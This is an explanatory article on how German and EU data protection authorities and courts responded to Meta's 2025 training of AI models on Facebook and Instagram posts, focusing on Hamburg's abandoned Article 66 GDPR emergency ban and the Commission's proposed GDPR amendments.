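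The judges wrote in passing that the training data and the model seemed certain to contain data about children, people without accounts, and sensitive matters. They inferred this from Meta's statement that the model was extremely unlikely to output personal data about private individuals, which they took to mean that it could output such data.

SOMI then brought a collective action in Germany in February 2026, seeking damages for users over the AI training and what it calls the chatbot's "addictive design", according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026).

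noyb's letter of May 2025 had threatened something larger. As an organisation entitled to bring collective actions under EU law, it said that it could seek an EU-wide injunction that would force Meta to delete any model trained unlawfully, followed by a claim for damages. At €500 for each of Meta's European users, it put the total at about €200 billion. Yet noyb's public register of its collective actions, which includes another case filed in June 2026, still lists the Meta injunction as "planned", with no court and no filing date.

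Verbraucherzentrale NRW does not appear to have filed a main case by late 2026 either. Its chief executive, Wolfgang Schuldzinski, said on the day of the ruling that considerable doubts remained about whether the training was legal.

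## The Hamburg authority considers a three-month ban and decides against it

While Verbraucherzentrale NRW was asking the Cologne court for an injunction, the Hamburg authority was preparing a temporary ban. It could impose the ban without going to court, but it needed a reason to bypass the Irish authority.

### The emergency route in Article 66

Normally the Hamburg authority can only send its objections to the Irish authority. If the national authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, which can take many months. Article 66 GDPR provides a faster, two-stage procedure.

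At the national stage, an authority may act alone if, in exceptional circumstances, it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Its order applies only on its own territory and for no more than three months. It must immediately inform the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission of the order and its reasons. The authority has to show urgency unless the lead authority has left a formal request for assistance unanswered for a month, in which case urgency is presumed under the GDPR.

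At the European stage, an authority that has issued such an order can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board decides by simple majority within two weeks. If the Board calls for final measures, the lead authority has to impose them on the company across the European Economic Area. Under Article 66(3), an authority that has not issued an order can also apply to the Board if it thinks the responsible authority has failed to act in an urgent case.

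Authorities had used this route against Meta's companies twice before, with opposite results. In May 2021, Hamburg banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes for three months, and asked the Board to extend the ban to all of Europe. The Board refused in July because it found neither urgency nor enough proof of an infringement, and instead told the Irish authority to investigate. In July 2023, Norway banned Meta from targeting ads at Norwegians based on their behaviour without their consent, and backed the ban with a fine of one million kroner a day. That October, the Board agreed with Norway and ordered the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

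Norway had much stronger grounds for its ban. The Irish authority had already found part of Meta's advertising practice unlawful, and the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Meta ten days before Norway acted. No authority or court had made a comparable finding about AI training when noyb asked for an Article 66 measure in its June 2024 complaints, or when Hamburg considered one a year later.

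### From the letter to the decision

On 22 May 2025, the day of the Cologne hearing, the Hamburg authority confirmed that it had sent Meta's Irish company a "hearing letter". German authorities normally have to let a company comment before issuing an order against it. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* that an order could have stopped Meta from training on "historical" data in Germany for up to three months. Meta had until Monday morning, 26 May, to reply, which left Hamburg about a day to act before the training started. The Irish authority told Brandstätter that it saw no need for an urgency measure for the time being.

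It is unclear whether Hamburg sent the letter before or after the Irish statement of 21 May. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* places it afterwards, which would make it a direct challenge to the lead authority. The Hamburg authority's annual report dates the letter to a time when the two authorities still seemed to agree that Meta could not use historical posts on the basis of legitimate interest. According to the report, the Irish authority then "surprisingly" accepted that basis a few days before the training began, after some minor concessions by Meta.

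Fuchs disclosed the plan for a three-month ban on 22 May, while appearing as an expert before the court in Cologne. The court ruled for Meta the next day, and Fuchs dropped the plan on 27 May. He told Brandstätter that a halt in Germany would not be suitable "for resolving differing assessments for Europe as a whole" (*Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says*, 2025).

Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order* (2025) adds that the commissioner had considered the Cologne ruling, and that the European authorities were planning to evaluate Meta's approach anyway. The other German authorities agreed with the decision. The Hamburg authority later gave much the same reasons in its annual report, and added the Irish authority's public view that the training was unproblematic.

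### Whether Hamburg had opened a procedure

Sources disagree on whether Hamburg initiated an urgency procedure. On 23 May, noyb announced that the authority had "issued" one against both Meta and the Irish authority. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) cites press reports that Hamburg had initiated one, and Leaders League's *Germany backs down as Meta moves forward with AI training* (2025) says Hamburg initiated one and then abandoned it. According to Digital Policy Alert, Hamburg decided against initiating one. The Hamburg authority's own annual report is also unclear. It describes the letter as preparing a "possible" procedure, but two pages later says that the authority did not continue "the" procedure.

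The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Under German administrative law, a procedure begins when an authority takes outward steps to prepare an order, so the hearing letter probably opened one. In April 2021, when Hamburg had likewise only invited Facebook to comment, it announced that it had opened proceedings. But a company has to comply only once the authority adopts a measure. Hamburg adopted none in 2025, so it never prohibited Meta from training.

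noyb's version goes too far in one respect. Hamburg could have issued an order against Meta, but only the Board could have required the Irish authority to act, and there is no sign that Hamburg had asked it to.

### What the commissioner objected to

According to the Cologne judgment, Fuchs accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training and that Meta needed user data for it in principle, though he had doubts about particularly intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers. He also accepted that people who posted publicly from 27 May 2025 had to expect their posts, including pictures, to end up in the training data.

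Fuchs objected mainly to the use of older posts. He told the judges that AI that merely improves an existing service differs fundamentally from a separate model that anyone can use. Users might expect the first but not the second. In its annual report, the HmbBfDI writes that no Facebook user in 2015 could have foreseen that their posts would train an open-source AI model ten years later. According to the report, Fuchs also told the court that objection forms and clear notices are of limited help with special categories of data.

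Pesch, relying on her two sources from the hearing, reports that Fuchs expressed "serious concerns" about whether the training complied with the GDPR. This sounds harsher than the judgment's account of his position, but the two are compatible. The judges mostly cited Fuchs where he supported their reasoning, and people at the hearing would have remembered that he wanted to stop Meta.

His agreement in principle was also less useful to Meta than it looks. Hamburg defines historical posts as those from before the training started, or at least from before Meta first announced it in 2024. Under the first definition, every post Meta had on the morning of 27 May was historical, so it would have had no posts from German users to train on that day. Under the second, it would have had about a year's worth. Either way, Meta would have been unable to use most of what Germans had posted since the networks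 began.

*Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* objects that hardly any AI developer could show that people expected their data to be used for training, and that the same reasoning would have made search engines illegal in 1998. Anyone on the internet could already read these posts. The Cologne judges agreed with Fuchs that users had not expected the training, but thought that the chance to object made up for it. This is the main disagreement, and the search engine comparison doesn't resolve it.

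### The 2024 paper on language models

The same commentary calls Hamburg's resistance "quite puzzling" because the authority had earlier published a paper on AI that the commentary describes as very pragmatic. That paper, HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten* (2024), appeared in July, a month after Meta paused its first attempt. Its central thesis is that a language model does not store personal data.

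The argument starts from the way these models split text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word, and convert each one into numbers. During training, a model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. In the paper's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model may learn that "ller" often follows "Mü", but in the authority's view this is information about language, not about Mia Müller. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they serve to identify a particular person or that person's property, which tokens don't do.

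The authority knew that researchers had got some models to reproduce training data, but it argued that output can match training data by coincidence, and that such attacks take expertise, money and usually access to the original training data. This may be more effort than the legal test for identifying someone takes into account. The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the whole training set from a model. This last argument is weak, because someone who wants one person's phone number doesn't need the rest of the training set, and if a model reliably produces the number, it hardly matters that it is stored as fragments.

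The paper concludes that people cannot demand that a company delete their data from the model itself, though they have rights over what goes into and comes out of a chatbot built on it. It also concludes that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, this does not make it unlawful for someone else to use it. But the paper says the training itself must comply with the GDPR.

This is less puzzling than the commentary suggests, because the paper was lenient towards companies that use models, not towards those that train them. If anything, it strengthens the case for an emergency ban, since an authority that thinks deletion requests don't apply to a finished model has to stop unlawful training before it happens.

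According to Pesch's sources, Fuchs abandoned the paper's central thesis "on the spot" at the Cologne hearing. The change was probably less sudden, though he may well have first announced it publicly there. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board had concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must check case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The HmbBfDI, which helped to draft that opinion, writes that the opinion replaces the Hamburg paper. The authority's practice seems to have changed less. It still concentrates on safeguards in the finished AI system, which it had compared to a vehicle with the model as its engine.

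### A common European line, or backing down

Good practical arguments support Fuchs's decision. A ban imposed on 27 May would have expired in late August, well before Meta's report to the Irish authority was due in October. Meta could have trained on other Europeans' posts in the meantime and added the German ones afterwards. To get a permanent measure, Hamburg would have needed a majority on the Board against the lead authority, days after a German court had ruled for Meta. Hamburg had lost at the Board in 2021 and would probably have lost again.

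Fuchs's stated reason, that a German ban was the wrong tool for settling a European disagreement, is less convincing because Article 66 also has a European stage. Hamburg could have asked the Board for an urgent decision under Article 66(3) without banning anything in Germany, and the answer would have come by mid-June. Perhaps Fuchs expected to lose and did not want to give Meta a formal victory, though he hasn't said so. The Cologne ruling, a summary decision in a dispute between Meta and a consumer association, did not bind the authority.

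Fuchs said in Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court* that his office still believed the training should stop, and that he was "quite sure" the Court of Justice would eventually decide the matter. He also conceded that the outcome gave other European companies a green light to train on public posts.

But the Court of Justice can only decide if a case reaches it. If Hamburg had issued an order, Meta would very likely have challenged it, and a German court could then have referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice. Without an order, a referral depends on somebody else suing. Verbraucherzentrale NRW told the same magazine that it was still considering whether to pursue a main case.

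The HmbBfDI itself, probably unintentionally, makes the harshest criticism of waiting. In its annual report, it complains that the fast court proceedings made the training appear legitimate, although experts seriously doubt that training on this scale is legal. It adds that a later win in a main case or at the Court of Justice would be of little use, because the data of millions of users has irrevocably gone into the model. This criticism of the courts also applies to the authority's own decision to wait for a European evaluation. Deciding against the ban was reasonable given what Hamburg could win, but it did not protect users whose old posts Meta was about to use.

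Other German officials were also critical. heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"* reports that Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal commissioner, called the Irish position "misguided", at least in such a sweeping form. She thought Meta should need specific consent at least for data it had already collected, and wanted legislators to decide whether to allow the practice. On the same panel in Berlin, Andreas Mundt, the president of the Federal Cartel Office, said he had needed about half an hour to find Facebook's objection button. He did not commit to a competition case against Meta over the training or rule one out.

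### What came of the European evaluation

Very little has been published from the evaluation that Hamburg was waiting for. Hamburg seems to have expected more than Meta's own October 2025 report on its safeguards, since the Hamburg authority's annual report describes a comprehensive examination and a report that the Irish authority had announced for that month. "This report is not yet available", the HmbBfDI wrote in 2026. Meta may have delivered its own report to Dublin on time, but the Irish authority does not appear to have published it.

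The DPC (2026) reports that in 2025 it continued to regulate how large technology companies train generative AI, in close cooperation with the other European authorities. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists Meta's training under "ongoing engagement". X, by contrast, faces an "ongoing inquiry" into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent. An inquiry is a formal investigation that can end in a fine or a ban.

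The Irish authority may treat the two companies differently because Meta consulted it in advance and changed its plan in response. This is a likelier reason than the type of data, which hardly explains the difference. Pesch's sources had heard at the Cologne hearing that the Irish authority would open proceedings against Meta in October at the earliest, and she thought a huge fine was possible. There is no public sign of such proceedings, and the European Data Protection Board does not appear to have published its own evaluation.

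Hamburg found some support from a court in Schleswig, where it also gave evidence in August 2025. It reports that the judges made clear at the hearing that they only partly shared the Cologne court's view of the legal basis. They dismissed the case as too late, so they never ruled on that question, and the account of their view comes from Hamburg, which had argued against Meta's use of older posts.

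### The Commission's proposal to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment to the GDPR would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people affected outweigh the company's. Companies would have to offer an unconditional right to object, much as Meta did in 2025.

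Another amendment would create an exception for special categories of data that remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove any such data it finds or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the data from appearing in the model's output. Meta could then rely on a written rule instead of the Cologne court's theory that the Article 9 prohibition needs "activation". The amendment also makes that theory look weaker as a reading of the current law, since a new exception is most useful if the existing text does not already allow the training. Supporters of the theory can reply that the amendment merely clarifies the law.

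The proposal would do less to settle the argument about older posts. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of users, and Fuchs could still argue that nobody posting in 2015 expected their posts to train an AI model. noyb opposes the changes because it says they would favor AI over other, often less risky, uses of personal data. Specht-Riemenschneider had asked legislators to decide, but the Commission's proposal leans away from requiring the consent she wanted for existing data.

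The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the amendments before they take effect. Even then, a court deciding on damages for the 2025 training would normally have to apply the GDPR as it stood at the time.
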